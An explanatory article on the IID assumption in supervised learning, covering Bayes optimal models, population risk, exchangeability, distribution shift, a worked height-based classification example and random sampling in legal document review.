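# The IID assumption in supervised learning: Bayes optimal models, population risk, and when deployment resembles training

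## What the assumption says

In supervised learning, a program learns a prediction rule from examples labeled with the correct answer. Most of the theory and everyday practice assumes that these examples are independent and identically distributed (IID). Roughly, this means that every case comes from the same source, no case affects another, and the cases on which people later use the rule come from that source too.

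The assumption is much older than machine learning. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, finds it in Jacob Bernoulli's law of large numbers. Vovk also describes the standing objection to it, which Leibniz raised in a letter to Bernoulli, that causes change and probabilities change with them.

Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, introduces supervised learning with a university course. The teacher wants to use a student's average homework grade, on a 100-point scale, to predict whether the student will pass the final exam. The teacher learns a rule from last year's students, whose grades and results are known. The rule might predict a pass above some grade and a fail below it. The teacher then applies it to this year's students, whose results are not yet known, perhaps to decide who may sit the exam.

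### Population, loss and risk

The input is x (here the homework average), and the correct answer is y (pass or fail). A model is a function f that takes x and returns a prediction f(x). The population, P, is the probability distribution over pairs (x, y) from which the cases come. It determines how common each homework average is and how often students with that average pass.

A loss function, loss(f(x), y), assigns a number to each mistake. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Squared loss, common when y is a number, is (f(x) − y)². In practice, some mistakes are often worse than others. Columbia University's lecture slides *Statistical models for prediction* (2023) use the example of a spam filter, where sending an important email to the spam folder is far worse than letting spam into the inbox and so should have a higher loss. In Seldin's fire alarm example, a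 missed fire costs 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a needless call to the fire brigade costs 2,000, so the alarm should ring whenever the chance of fire exceeds about 1 in 1,500. If the house is worth 10,000,000 kroner and the chance of fire is the same, the threshold drops to about 1 in 5,000.

The population risk of a model is its expected loss on a fresh case from the population:

R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

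Under zero-one loss this is just the probability of getting a new case wrong. Nobody can compute it without knowing P. What anyone can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on n given examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

A model's empirical risk can be very different from its population risk. A one-nearest-neighbour model predicts, for each student, the result of the most similar student in the training examples. Each training student's closest match is that same student, so the model's empirical risk is zero even if it predicts badly for new students. The exception is when two training students have the same grade but different results.

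The Bayes optimal model, f*, has the lowest population risk among all functions of x, and its risk, R* = R(f*), is called the Bayes risk. Under zero-one loss, f* predicts the more probable answer for each x, but it can still make mistakes. If 70% of students with an average of 60 pass, f* predicts a pass for all of them and is wrong about 30% of them. The Bayes risk also depends on which inputs x includes. If x contains five assignment grades instead of just their average, f* can distinguish between students who have the same average, so the Bayes risk may fall. It cannot rise, because the average can be computed from the five grades.

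Excess risk, R(f) − R*, is the part of a model's error that a better model could remove. *Classification Fundamentals*, a set of MIT course notes, states that with unlimited IID examples and a mild smoothness condition, the one-nearest-neighbour model has at most twice the Bayes risk, so its excess risk is at most R*.

In practice a learning method does not search all functions. It picks from a hypothesis class, H, such as all thresholds on the average grade, or all settings of the weights in a given neural network. If f̂ is the model it picks, and R_H is the lowest population risk in the class, then

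R(f̂) − R* = (R_H − R*) + (R(f̂) − R_H).

The term R_H − R* is the extra risk from restricting the choice to the class, and R(f̂) − R_H is the extra risk from choosing with a finite sample. A richer class lowers the first and, in the classical account, raises the second. Seldin compares the second effect to selecting an archer for a competition by giving each candidate one trial shot. The more poor archers try out, the more likely it is that one of them hits the bullseye by luck and is selected. According to MIT's notes, very large neural networks often break the classical pattern, fitting their training data perfectly and still improving on new cases as they grow.

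### Four claims under one name

People who call their data IID are usually making four claims at once, and they seldom need all four for the same purpose.

Part of the IID assumption is that all the training cases come from a single distribution, so the training average estimates the average over that distribution. If the course changed its exam halfway through last year, the examples from before and after the change describe different relations between homework and results, and a threshold fitted to all the examples may suit neither exam.

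Another is that the training cases are independent of one another. Independence is what makes a large dataset worth more than a small one. Columbia's slides give an extreme violation: take one genuine draw from P and copy it n times. Every entry in the file has the right distribution, and the file contains one case's worth of information. Milder dependence does surprising damage too. Hennig (2021), in *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations*, considers n measurements with variance σ² in which every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

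(1 − ρ)σ²/n + ρσ²,

and the ρσ² stays put however large n grows. With ρ = 0.01, a correlation few people would notice, 10,000 cases fix the average about as well as 99 independent ones would.

In practice, the most important part of the assumption is that the cases met in use come from the same distribution as the examples. If they don't, R(f) is still well defined, but it is the risk on a different population from the one the model will be used on. Any difference between the distribution of the training or test cases and that of the cases in use is called distribution shift. If this year's students do more homework but pass at the same rate for a given grade, only the distribution of inputs has changed (covariate shift). If the exam gets harder, so that students with a grade of 60 pass less often than before, the distribution of answers given the inputs has changed (concept shift). If passes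 become more or less common overall, but the distribution of grades stays the same among students who pass and among those who fail, the change is called label shift.

The assumption also says that the test cases played no part in choosing the model, which is a claim about the developer's conduct more than about the data. A held-out test set is a batch of labelled cases that the developer keeps out of training and uses to estimate population risk. Seldin explains why this works by imagining that a held-out student is exchanged for a new student from the same population. The model stays the same because it never depended on the held-out student, so its expected loss on the two students is equal and the test score is an unbiased estimate of R(f). If a training student were exchanged instead, the method might return a different model. A developer who tries a nearest-neighbour model, dislikes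 its test score, trains a neural network and keeps whichever scored better has used the test set for selection, so the winning score is no longer unbiased, even if the file is still called a test set.

Duplicates can make this last claim false even when no one does anything wrong. *Testing Independence of Exchangeable Random Variables* (Hutter, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a dataset scraped from the internet with three copies of every item. If the developer sets aside a random 10% for testing, about 99% of the test items will have a copy in the training set. A model that only memorises the training set will then score almost perfectly on the test but fail on new data.

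### Training to test, test to use, training to use

Sorting these claims by which sets of cases they connect is useful because the consequences of a failure depend on where it occurs.

How well a model does on the test depends on whether the training data resembles the test data. When the two differ, the model scores poorly and the developer finds out, which makes this the least dangerous kind of mismatch. It is also the easiest to prevent, because shuffling one dataset and splitting it at random puts the same kinds of cases in both sets.

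Whether a test score is a useful guide to a model's performance in deployment depends on how closely the test data resemble the data the model will be used on. How the model was built doesn't matter here. Someone could train it on another university's students, or set the threshold by guesswork, and a test on students like those it will be used on would still give a fair estimate of its error. If the model is then used on different kinds of students, the test score stays the same even though it may no longer reflect the model's error.

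People ultimately care about whether training data resembles the data the model meets in use, because that determines whether what the model learned still applies. The two can match even when the test set is unrepresentative. If the test set contains only borderline students, for example, the score will understate how well the model performs in use.

Randomly splitting last year's students secures the link from training to test, but not the other two links. For dated data such as product reviews, Seldin suggests a partial remedy: training on the earlier cases and validating on the later ones. This gives some idea of how much the data drifted in the past, but inferring next year's drift from it still takes judgement.

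Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, argue that a trained model generalises from test cases to further cases only if people are also right to infer that the conditions of use resemble those of testing. They argue that learning theory cannot justify this human inference without circularity, because its guarantees assume IID or exchangeable cases, which is the uniformity in question. That seems right, though the problem is an old one that applies to all learning from experience. As a fallback, they propose keeping a running record of how competing methods perform as conditions change and weighting the methods by that record. This provably ends up performing close to the best of the candidates, even under arbitrary shifts, but it does not guarantee that the best candidate is any good.

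### Exchangeability, and why symmetry is often enough

Many arguments that assume IID cases use only a weaker property, exchangeability. Cases z₁, …, zₙ, each a pair (x, y), are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. IID cases are always exchangeable, but exchangeable cases need not be independent. If a shuffled pack of cards is dealt face up, every order is equally likely, so the sequence is exchangeable, even though the first 51 cards determine the last. The same is true of random draws without replacement in general.

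Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, treat exchangeability as a judgement that the order of the cases carries no information. In their example, someone draws with replacement from an urn with an unknown mix of white and coloured balls. The draws are physically independent, but a forecaster who treated them as independent in her own probabilities could never learn from them, because her forecast for the next draw would be the same after a hundred draws as before the first. She should instead treat the draws as independent *given* the mix. Since she does not know the mix, she learns about it from each draw, which also informs her forecast for the next one.

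De Finetti's theorem makes this general. For any infinite exchangeable sequence there is a probability distribution μ over possible populations Q such that, for every n,

Pr(z₁, …, zₙ) = ∫ Q(z₁) · … · Q(zₙ) dμ(Q).

If a sequence could go on forever and the order of its cases is irrelevant, it behaves as if someone had first picked a population at random and then drawn every case independently from it. De Finetti proved this for yes-or-no sequences around 1930 and for real-valued ones in 1937, according to *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009). So anyone who assumes that order is irrelevant in such a sequence is also assuming that the cases are IID draws from an unknown population.

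The theorem assumes that the sequence continues for ever, and *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) points out that it is false in general for finite sequences. Suppose an urn holds one white and one black ball, and both are drawn. White-black and black-white each have probability one half, so the pair is exchangeable. But independent draws from a population with a share q of white balls give two whites with probability q² and two blacks with probability (1 − q)². These cannot both be zero, as they are for the urn, so no mixture of such populations matches it.

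For prediction, exchangeability of a finite set of cases is often enough. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the central step: if the n past cases and the one future case are exchangeable, and we know their values but not their order, the future case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Suppose the teacher fixes a model, measures its error on 99 held-out students and then applies it to a new student. If all 100 students are exchangeable, the chance that the new student's error is larger than each of the other 99 errors is at most 1 in 100. This holds even if the teacher doesn't know P and the students aren't independent.

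Conformal prediction, which covers methods that predict a set of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate, rests on this argument. Vovk reports a result by Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman that assuming IID rather than only exchangeability gains little here, because any set-prediction method that is valid for IID data has a conformal counterpart that is nearly as precise. At least part of learning theory also carries over to exchangeable data, and *Predictive PAC learnability* (2010) sets up a version of it for exchangeable inputs.

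The useful condition is train-deployment symmetry, which means that swapping the cases used to train or test a model with the cases it is later used on would not change their joint distribution. Shuffling a spreadsheet of student records makes its rows exchangeable with one another, but it does not make them exchangeable with next year's students, because those students are not in the spreadsheet.

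### Why the data alone cannot settle the matter

It would be convenient to check the assumption by looking at the dataset. To a large extent this is impossible, and Hennig's correlated measurements show how bad the problem can be. Suppose an exam turns out harder than usual and every student's mark drops by the same unknown amount. Each mark is then

μ + Z + Eᵢ,

where μ is the long-run average, Z is the luck of this year's exam, shared by everyone, and Eᵢ is the student's own deviation. Across years, marks from the same exam are correlated. Within one year they scatter around μ + Z exactly as independent marks would scatter around a slightly different average. Hennig proves that no test on such a sample, of any size, can tell one value of the correlation from another, zero included. Marks from a few more years would show what another thousand students from the same year never could.

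He concludes that data can reveal dependence in only two situations: when the dependence follows something the analyst has recorded, such as time order, location or group membership, or when it makes a particular overall pattern much more or less likely than independence would. In both, the analyst must know beforehand what to look for. Hutter's results are consistent with this. If a dataset is well shuffled and contains no duplicates, no valid test can reject IID, provided the test assumes nothing about how the items resemble one another. Duplicates can provide evidence against IID. If every item appears exactly twice, for example, chance is a poor explanation, because it would also have produced singles and triples. Likewise, 26 cards dealt without a repeat would have a probability below 0.2% if each came independently from the 52 faces.

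*Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews tests that check cases in order as they arrive and raise an alarm when exchangeability fails. *A General Test for Independent and Identically Distributed Hypothesis* (2025) extends testing to complex objects such as images. These tests can detect violations of the assumption, but passing one means only that it did not find one kind of violation in the dataset, which contains no future cases.

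The IID assumption describes how someone obtained the cases. Two spreadsheets of students could match in every cell even if the registrar picked the students in one by lot and the other lists the first students to answer an email. The first supports conclusions about the whole student body, but the second may not, and a reader couldn't tell from the numbers which is which.

Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, go further and deny that there is a true P to draw from. In their credit default example, only three borrowers among millions share a certain very favourable profile, and two of those three defaulted. It is hard to call two thirds the "true" probability of default for that profile, because one more borrower would change it, and so would counting borrowers over twenty years instead of ten. They conclude that the Bayes optimal model is the wrong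 target and that the theory should be about finite populations of actual cases. They show that classical learning theory carries over almost unchanged if the training set is drawn without replacement from such a population.

Finite populations also allow a concrete account of bad sampling, which they take from the statistician Meng. For N cases of which l are in the sample, the gap between a model's average error on the sample and on all N is, up to sign,

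ρ · √((N − l)/l) · σ,

where ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and having a large error, and σ is the standard deviation of the error. Take a million people, a sample of 10,000 and a model that is wrong about 10% of the time, so that σ = 0.3. A correlation of just 0.01 then moves the measured error rate by about three percentage points.

The credit example has force because the inputs are so detailed that hardly anyone shares a profile. With one homework average as the input and thousands of students, the ratios are steadier, and Höltgen and Williamson themselves accept that a generating distribution is a useful idealisation for very stable set-ups such as gambling devices. In the later version of their argument, *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2026), they direct their advice at the social world. A reader can keep P as a modelling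 device and still accept that somebody has to choose which people "the population" includes, over which years, and in what detail they are recorded.

### Bayes optimal is not the same as Bayesian

The two terms share a name and mean different things. "Bayes optimal" describes a model's standing relative to one population and one loss. There is no prior anywhere in the definition. "Bayesian" describes a way of reasoning when the population is unknown: start with a prior distribution over the possibilities, update it on the data to get a posterior, and predict by averaging over what remains plausible. With θ standing for the unknown population and D for the data seen so far, the Bayesian forecast for a new case is

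p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) dπ(θ | D),

where π(θ | D) is the posterior.

A coin toss shows how a Bayesian's prediction can differ from the Bayes optimal one. If a coin lands heads 40% of the time, the Bayes optimal prediction is tails on every toss, with a risk of 0.4. Suppose a Bayesian does not know this and has a prior that treats every bias as equally likely. After h heads in t tosses, the Bayesian's probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(t + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule. If three of the first four tosses are heads, which is not rare for this coin, that probability is 4/6. The Bayesian, reasoning correctly from misleading data, then predicts heads and has a risk of 0.6, which is an excess risk of 0.2.

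When the prior describes a real population, Bayesian prediction is the Bayes optimal model for that population. Suppose a mint stamps coins whose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the task is to predict a fresh coin's fifth toss from its first four. Each case in this population is a whole coin rather than a single toss, with the first four tosses as the input and the fifth as the answer. Averaged over coins, no rule is wrong less often than Bayesian prediction with a uniform prior. The mint is a physical example of the two-step process in de Finetti's theorem.

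For a single coin, the two also converge as tosses accumulate. After a few thousand tosses, the posterior is concentrated around 40%, and the Bayesian predicts tails too. They don't converge if the prior gave no weight to biases near 40%, however many tosses there are.

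## Predicting sex from height: a population known in full

Normally nobody knows P, so nobody can work out the Bayes optimal model or say exactly how far another model falls short of it. A teaching example can avoid this problem by stipulating the population. *Statistical Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from the Czech Technical University in Prague, does this for predicting a person's sex from their height.

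The slides describe a population with two classes, labeled +1 and −1, which here are men and women. Men make up 70% of the population and women 30%. Heights in each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7 cm, and the mean is 176 cm for men and 161 cm for women. Each case is a man with probability 0.7 or a woman with probability 0.3, with a height drawn from the distribution for that class.

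This determines the probability that a person of height x is a man, written η(x). By Bayes' rule,

η(x) = 0.7 · p(x | man) / [0.7 · p(x | man) + 0.3 · p(x | woman)].

It comes to about 15% at 160 cm, 79% at 170 cm and 94% at 175 cm.

### Why the likelier class is the best guess

Under zero-one loss, the population risk is the probability of a wrong answer. Splitting it up by height gives

R(f) = ∫ Pr(f(x) ≠ y | x) · p(x) dx.

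At a given height x, a model that predicts "man" is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and one that predicts "woman" is wrong with probability η(x). Predicting the more likely sex therefore gives the lowest possible error at that height, min(η(x), 1 − η(x)).

A model that can be any function of x can make the better choice at every height at once, because its answer at 160 cm places no constraint on its answer at 170 cm. Doing so makes the integrand as small as possible everywhere, and so the integral too. The Bayes optimal model f* therefore predicts "man" whenever η(x) is at least one half, and the Bayes risk is

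R* = E[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))].

To find where η(x) crosses one half, take the logarithm of the odds. The two curves have the same spread, so the terms in x² cancel and leave a straight line:

ln[η(x) / (1 − η(x))] = ln(0.7/0.3) + (15/49) · (x − 168.5).

Here 15 is the distance between the means, 49 is the variance and 168.5 is the midpoint between the means. The line crosses zero at

θ* = 168.5 − (49/15) · ln(7/3) ≈ 165.7 cm.

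The threshold is below the midpoint because men are more common. Someone who is 167 cm tall is closer to the average woman than to the average man, but is still more likely to be a man.

With this threshold, f* misclassifies the 7.1% of men who are shorter than 165.7 cm and the 25.0% of women who are taller. The Bayes risk is therefore 0.7 × 0.071 + 0.3 × 0.250, or about 12.5%. No other model based on height alone has a lower overall error rate, but a different loss is needed if it also matters how the errors are divided between men and women.

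The argument also works without bell curves. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, predicts the sex of abalone, a kind of sea snail, from the number of rings on the shell. With a complete count of the snails, one can see which sex is more common at each number of rings. The best rule is to predict "male" up to 8 rings and "female" from 9. The book then replaces the count with two skewed bell curves and gets the same rule. Describing the curves and the balance of the sexes takes seven numbers. The book points out that someone who had the complete count could look up each snail's sex and would not need to predict it.

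### A different loss gives a different optimum

The same approach works for other losses: at each x, choose the prediction with the lowest expected loss given that x. To use losses for numbers, code a man as 1 and a woman as 0. Under squared loss, a prediction a has expected loss

E[(a − y)² | x] = Var(y | x) + (a − E[y | x])².

The first term does not depend on a, so the best prediction is the conditional mean, E[y | x], which equals η(x) with this coding.

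Under absolute loss, |a − y|, the best prediction is the conditional median. Raising a prediction slightly reduces the loss for every answer above it and increases the loss for every answer below it, and these effects balance at the median. For a yes-or-no answer, the median is whichever answer is more likely.

Log loss applies to models that output probabilities. It is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If a model gives "man" probability q, its expected loss is −η ln q − (1 − η) ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = η. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) states the general result that the true conditional distribution is the optimal forecaster under log loss or the Brier score (squared error applied to probabilities), provided that the class of forecasters includes that distribution.

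If the two kinds of mistake have different losses, f* still predicts either "man" or "woman", but the threshold moves. When the loss for mistaking a woman for a man is five times the loss for the reverse, f* should predict "man" only if η(x) ≥ 5 · (1 − η(x)), which means η(x) must be at least 5/6. This puts the threshold at a height of about 171.0 cm.

For a person who is 170 cm tall, the optimal predictions are:

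| Loss | Optimal prediction in general | At 170 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | Likeliest answer | Man |
| Zero-one, with one mistake costing five times the other | Answer with the lower expected cost | Woman |
| Absolute | Conditional median | 1 |
| Squared | Conditional mean | 0.79 |
| Log | Full conditional probabilities | Man 79%, woman 21% |

A model that outputs the probability η(x) is more useful than one that outputs only the more likely sex, because its user can change how much each kind of error counts without retraining the model.

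The difference between the mean and the median is easier to see when the answer is a number. Suppose we guess the height of a random member of the same population, knowing nothing about them. The mean is 171.5 cm and the median is about 172.5 cm, because the smaller group of women stretches the distribution towards short heights. Guessing the mean gives an expected squared error of 96.3, compared with 97.2 for the median. Guessing the median gives the lower expected absolute error, 7.93 cm compared with 7.96 cm for the mean.

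*Loss functions arising from the index of agreement* (2025) makes the same point about trained models. When the outcome is skewed, a model trained to predict the median has lower absolute error but higher squared error than one trained to predict the mean. Statisticians call a loss strictly consistent for a quantity if only predicting that quantity minimises the expected loss. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (2025) gives the examples of squared error, which is strictly consistent for the mean, and absolute error, which is strictly consistent for the median. A ranking of models is therefore hard to interpret unless the loss is stated.

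### Costs and class shares

For two classes with any costs, write c_m for the cost of mistaking a man for a woman and c_w for the cost of the reverse. The threshold becomes

θ = 168.5 − (49/15) · ln[(0.7 · c_m) / (0.3 · c_w)].

Each class's share and cost appear only as a product. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) note that, in general, the optimisation problem stays the same as long as the ratio of the two products does. In the height example, making misclassified women 49/9 (about 5.4) times as costly as misclassified men moves the threshold exactly as far as reversing the class shares from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.7.

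One could therefore try to account for costs by changing the mix of training examples. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves a formula for the size of this change when there are two classes, but argues that rebalancing has little effect on the models that some standard methods produce. With those methods, it makes more sense to estimate the probabilities and move the threshold.

Losses and rewards can also make it worth acting on a very unlikely answer. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes a detector for a signal that is present in one case in a million. A false alarm brings a loss of 100, and a correct detection brings a reward of 1,000,000. If both kinds of error had the same loss, the detector should report a signal only when the measurement is about a million times more likely with a signal than without one. With these values, a factor of about 100 is enough. The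 optimal detector may then report mostly false alarms.

### More data and better inputs

The Bayes risk is 12.5% because men and women overlap in height. At 165.7 cm, half of people are men and half are women. Another million measurements would help a learner find the threshold more precisely, but it still could not determine the sex of someone at that height from height alone.

Adding another input might lower the Bayes risk. Suppose a second measurement separates the sexes as well as height does and is independent of height among men and among women. Using both measurements puts the classes √2 times as far apart, relative to their spread, and the Bayes risk falls to about 5.8%. People sometimes call the Bayes risk "irreducible error", but it is irreducible only for a given set of inputs.

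An informative input does not always reduce the Bayes risk, though. Suppose a test changes a tall person's probability of being a man from 95% to either 90% or 99%. The test is informative, but the best guess is "man" either way, so the error rate stays the same. Under zero-one loss, an input helps only if it sometimes changes which answer is more likely. Under log loss, the same test would lower the Bayes risk, because log loss depends on the probability assigned to the correct answer.

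### Measuring the distance from the optimum

For zero-one loss there is an exact formula for excess risk. Where a model f agrees with f*, the two have the same chance of error. Where they disagree, one has an error probability of η(x) and the other 1 − η(x), and f has the larger of the two. The difference is |2η(x) − 1|. Averaging over the population gives

R(f) − R* = E[ |2η(x) − 1| · 1{f(x) ≠ f*(x)} ],

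where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. MIT's course notes prove the optimality of f* with a version of this identity for a single x.

Suppose someone ignores the class shares and puts the threshold at the midpoint, 168.5 cm. This model disagrees with f* only for people between 165.7 and 168.5 cm, who make up about 8.2% of the population. The midpoint rule misclassifies the men in this range, about 5.0% of the population, while f* misclassifies the women, about 3.2%. The excess risk is the difference, about 1.7 percentage points, which brings the total risk to 14.2%.

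Disagreements near the threshold add little to the error rate, because the two sexes are almost equally likely there. A model can therefore estimate η(x) badly and still classify almost optimally, as long as its estimate is on the correct side of one half. It would do worse under log loss, which penalizes inaccurate probabilities.

### Three sources of excess risk

The identity gives the size of the excess risk but not its cause. The usual analysis separates the limits of the hypothesis class from the effects of a finite sample, a split that *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) credits to Barron (1994). This analysis assumes the learner always finds f̂, the model in the class with the lowest empirical risk. A real training algorithm may stop early or get stuck and return another model, f̃.

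Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, add a third term for this:

R(f̃) − R* = (R_H − R*) + (R(f̂) − R_H) + (R(f̃) − R(f̂)).

The terms are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. NYU's *Intro & Supervised Learning Framework* (2026) uses the same split and notes that the approximation error is not random, because it depends only on the class and the population. The estimation error depends on the sample the learner drew, and typically goes to zero as the sample grows.

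Suppose a learner can choose any threshold on height. Since f* is a threshold, the approximation error is zero. If the threshold with the lowest error on a small sample happens to be 168.5 cm, the estimation error is 1.7 points. If the algorithm searches in coarse steps and stops at 170 cm, where the risk is 16.7%, the optimisation error is another 2.5 points.

Now suppose the learner can only choose between 160, 170 and 180 cm. The best of these is 170 cm, so a learner that picks it has the same excess risk as before, 4.2 points, but all of it is approximation error. More data and a finer search would have helped the first learner but can't help the second, which needs a larger class.

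A larger class of predictors can also allow overfitting. Franc (2025), in *Predictor Evaluation and Empirical Risk Minimization*, describes a population in which the input carries no information about the answer and 80% of answers are positive. Always answering "positive" has a risk of 0.2. A learner that memorises its training cases and answers "negative" for everything else has an empirical risk of zero but a population risk of 0.8, however large its finite training set. More data reliably reduces estimation error only if there are limits on which predictors the learner can choose.

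The optimisation error can be negative. If the search in the first example had stopped at 166 cm instead of reaching 168.5 cm, the resulting model would have had a higher empirical risk but a lower population risk. Bottou and Bousquet argue that precise optimisation is often wasteful when computing time is the limiting factor, because the empirical risk is only an approximation and the time could be used to process more examples. In their analysis of linear models, stochastic gradient methods, which update the model using one random example at a time, are the worst at minimising empirical risk but perform best on new cases for large problems.

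Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, define the optimisation error on the training data instead, as the gap between the empirical risk of f̃ and the lowest in the class. This version is never negative, but the three errors no longer add up to the excess risk. They only bound it:

expected excess risk ≤ approximation error + 2 · statistical error + optimisation error,

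where the statistical error is the expected value of the largest gap between empirical and population risk for any model in the class. For neural networks, much of the theory that Jiao and colleagues review assumes that the optimisation error is zero. The analyses that include it rely on specially structured networks and training procedures.

### Changing the population

We now keep the rule "man above 165.7 cm" but change the population we apply it to. A test set from the original population would give an error of about 12.5% in every row below.

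| Population in use | Error of the old rule | Bayes risk | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 |
| 30% men, 70% women | 19.6% | 12.5% | 7.1 points |
| 90% men, 10% women | 8.9% | 6.4% | 2.5 points |
| Only heights within 3 cm of the threshold, spread evenly | 38.9% | 38.9% | 0 |
| Both class means 7 cm higher | 19.3% | 12.5% | 6.8 points |
| 10% of answers flipped at random | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 |

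Reversing the class shares is an example of **label shift**. Men and women are as tall as before, so the rule still misclassifies 7.1% of men and 25.0% of women. But women now make up 70% of the population, so the overall error rises to 0.3 × 0.071 + 0.7 × 0.250, or 19.6%. The optimal threshold moves up to 171.3 cm, as far above the midpoint as the old one was below it.

When men make up 90% of the population, the old rule's error falls to 8.9%, but the rule goes from optimal to 2.5 percentage points worse than optimal. Someone who monitored only the error rate would wrongly conclude that the rule had improved.

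Measuring only people near the threshold produces **covariate shift**, provided that height alone decides who is included, so the share of men at each height stays the same. The proof that f* is optimal treats each height separately, so the rule remains optimal however common each height is. Its error still triples, because everyone measured is now at a height where sex is hard to predict. Reducing that error would require a more informative input, because retraining cannot improve on f*.

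Raising both class means produces **concept shift**. Of people 168.5 cm tall, 70% were men in the original population, but only about 21% are in the new one. The old threshold now misclassifies 63% of women, and the optimal threshold has moved up 7 cm with the means. The distribution of heights has also changed, so this is a mixture of concept and covariate shift, as many real changes are.

Randomly flipping 10% of the answers is a purer concept shift, since it does not change the distribution of heights. It moves every η(x) towards one half but none across it, so the old rule is still the best one, even though its error rises to 20.0%. Concept shift therefore does not always make a rule wrong, and when error rises by the same amount in two cases, a new rule may reduce it in one but not the other.

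The categories also overlap, because label shift changes the distribution of the label given the input. When the class shares are reversed, the share of men among people 168.5 cm tall falls from 70% to 30%, which is a concept shift by the literal definition. The narrower name is useful because it identifies what stayed the same, here the distribution of heights within each sex, and correcting for a shift depends on knowing that.

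### When covariate shift changes the best model

The threshold rule stayed optimal under covariate shift because the hypothesis class contained f*. If the class does not contain f*, the best rule available in it depends on which inputs are common.

Suppose a learner fits a straight line to the 0-or-1 answers under squared loss. The optimal prediction, η(x), is an S-shaped curve, which no straight line can match. With unlimited data from the original population, the best line is

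0.7 + 0.0327 · (x − 171.5).

The line fits fairly well where most people are, with an excess risk of about 0.017 under squared loss. If we use it only on people who are 190 cm tall, η(x) does not change, because nearly all of them are men, as in the original population. But the line predicts 1.31 for each of them, and its excess risk rises to about 0.094, more than five times as high.

The class contains a model that is nearly perfect for these people, one that outputs 1 at every height. The learner rejected it because it would have done badly on the original population, and more data from that population would only add evidence against it.

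A class that contains η(x) avoids this problem given unlimited data. With a finite sample, a flexible model can still fit the curve poorly at 190 cm and above, because only about 1.6% of the original population is that tall and the model would have few examples to learn from.

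## Sorting a fixed pool of documents: symmetry by random sampling

In the height example, the lecturers wrote the population down. Lawyers who search a company's files for a lawsuit also have a definite population, the documents on a server. They don't know which documents matter, but by reading a random sample they can measure how well a model sorts the rest.

In the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A large company may hold millions of emails, far more than its lawyers can read. In technology-assisted review, also called predictive coding, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a model trained on those labels sorts the rest.

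In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, gave what appears to be the first court approval of the method (Peck, 2012). Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its American public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination. MSL had over three million emails to search and wanted to review and hand over only the 40,000 that the model ranked highest, at a cost of about $5 each. Peck refused to fix that cut-off in advance because nobody knew how many relevant documents ranked below it.

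Under the protocol he approved, MSL's lawyers labelled a random sample of 2,399 emails, with a stated confidence level of 95% and a margin of error of two percentage points. They added documents found with keywords or picked by judgement, and trained the model on all of these. In each of up to seven rounds of correction, they then checked at least 500 documents that the software suggested. Finally, they were to draw another 2,399 at random from the documents the model had rejected and check whether any were relevant.

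The figure of 2,399 comes from a standard formula. Estimating a share to within two percentage points, 19 times out of 20, takes 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02² = 2,401 draws from an unlimited population in the worst case, when the share is one half. Correcting for a pool of three million lowers this to 2,399. A pool ten times as large would require only one or two more draws.

### Why drawing lots is enough

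Suppose the software shuffles a list of all N documents and gives the first n to the lawyers. Every order is equally likely, so the documents are exchangeable, which means that swapping labelled documents with unlabelled ones would not change their joint distribution. This holds for any set of documents because all the randomness comes from the shuffle, which the lawyers control. The emails may quote one another, arrive in bursts or come from thirty people with very different habits.

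As Hennig's exam marks showed, a shared influence can mislead someone who has data from only one year. It does no harm here, because the lawyers want to know only about this pool. If a company-wide event affected every email, its effect is part of what they are trying to measure.

We can define P as the uniform distribution over documents in the pool. A model's population risk under zero-one loss is then the share of the pool that it sorts wrongly. Sampled documents are IID if we draw them with replacement and exchangeable if we draw them without replacement.

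In Meng's formula, which Höltgen and Williamson use, the error of a sample depends on the correlation ρ between being in the sample and having a large loss. Selecting documents by a random shuffle keeps ρ close to zero, at about 1/√N, or 0.0006 for three million documents. For 2,399 draws and a share near one half, this gives a typical error of one point, and doubling it gives the two-point margin in the court's protocol.

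### Hoeffding's inequality

The two-point margin relies on a bell-curve approximation. Hoeffding's inequality gives a slightly wider margin that needs no approximation. If a loss always lies between 0 and 1, and someone fixes the model f before drawing n cases, then

Pr(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

The proof is short. Write ℓᵢ for the loss on case i and choose any λ > 0. Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds a with probability at most its mean divided by a, gives

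Pr(R̂(f) − R(f) ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λnε) · E[exp(λ · Σ(ℓᵢ − R(f)))].

With independent draws, the expectation splits into n equal factors, and each is at most exp(λ²/8) when losses lie between 0 and 1. The bound becomes exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). It is lowest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument bounds errors in the other direction, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

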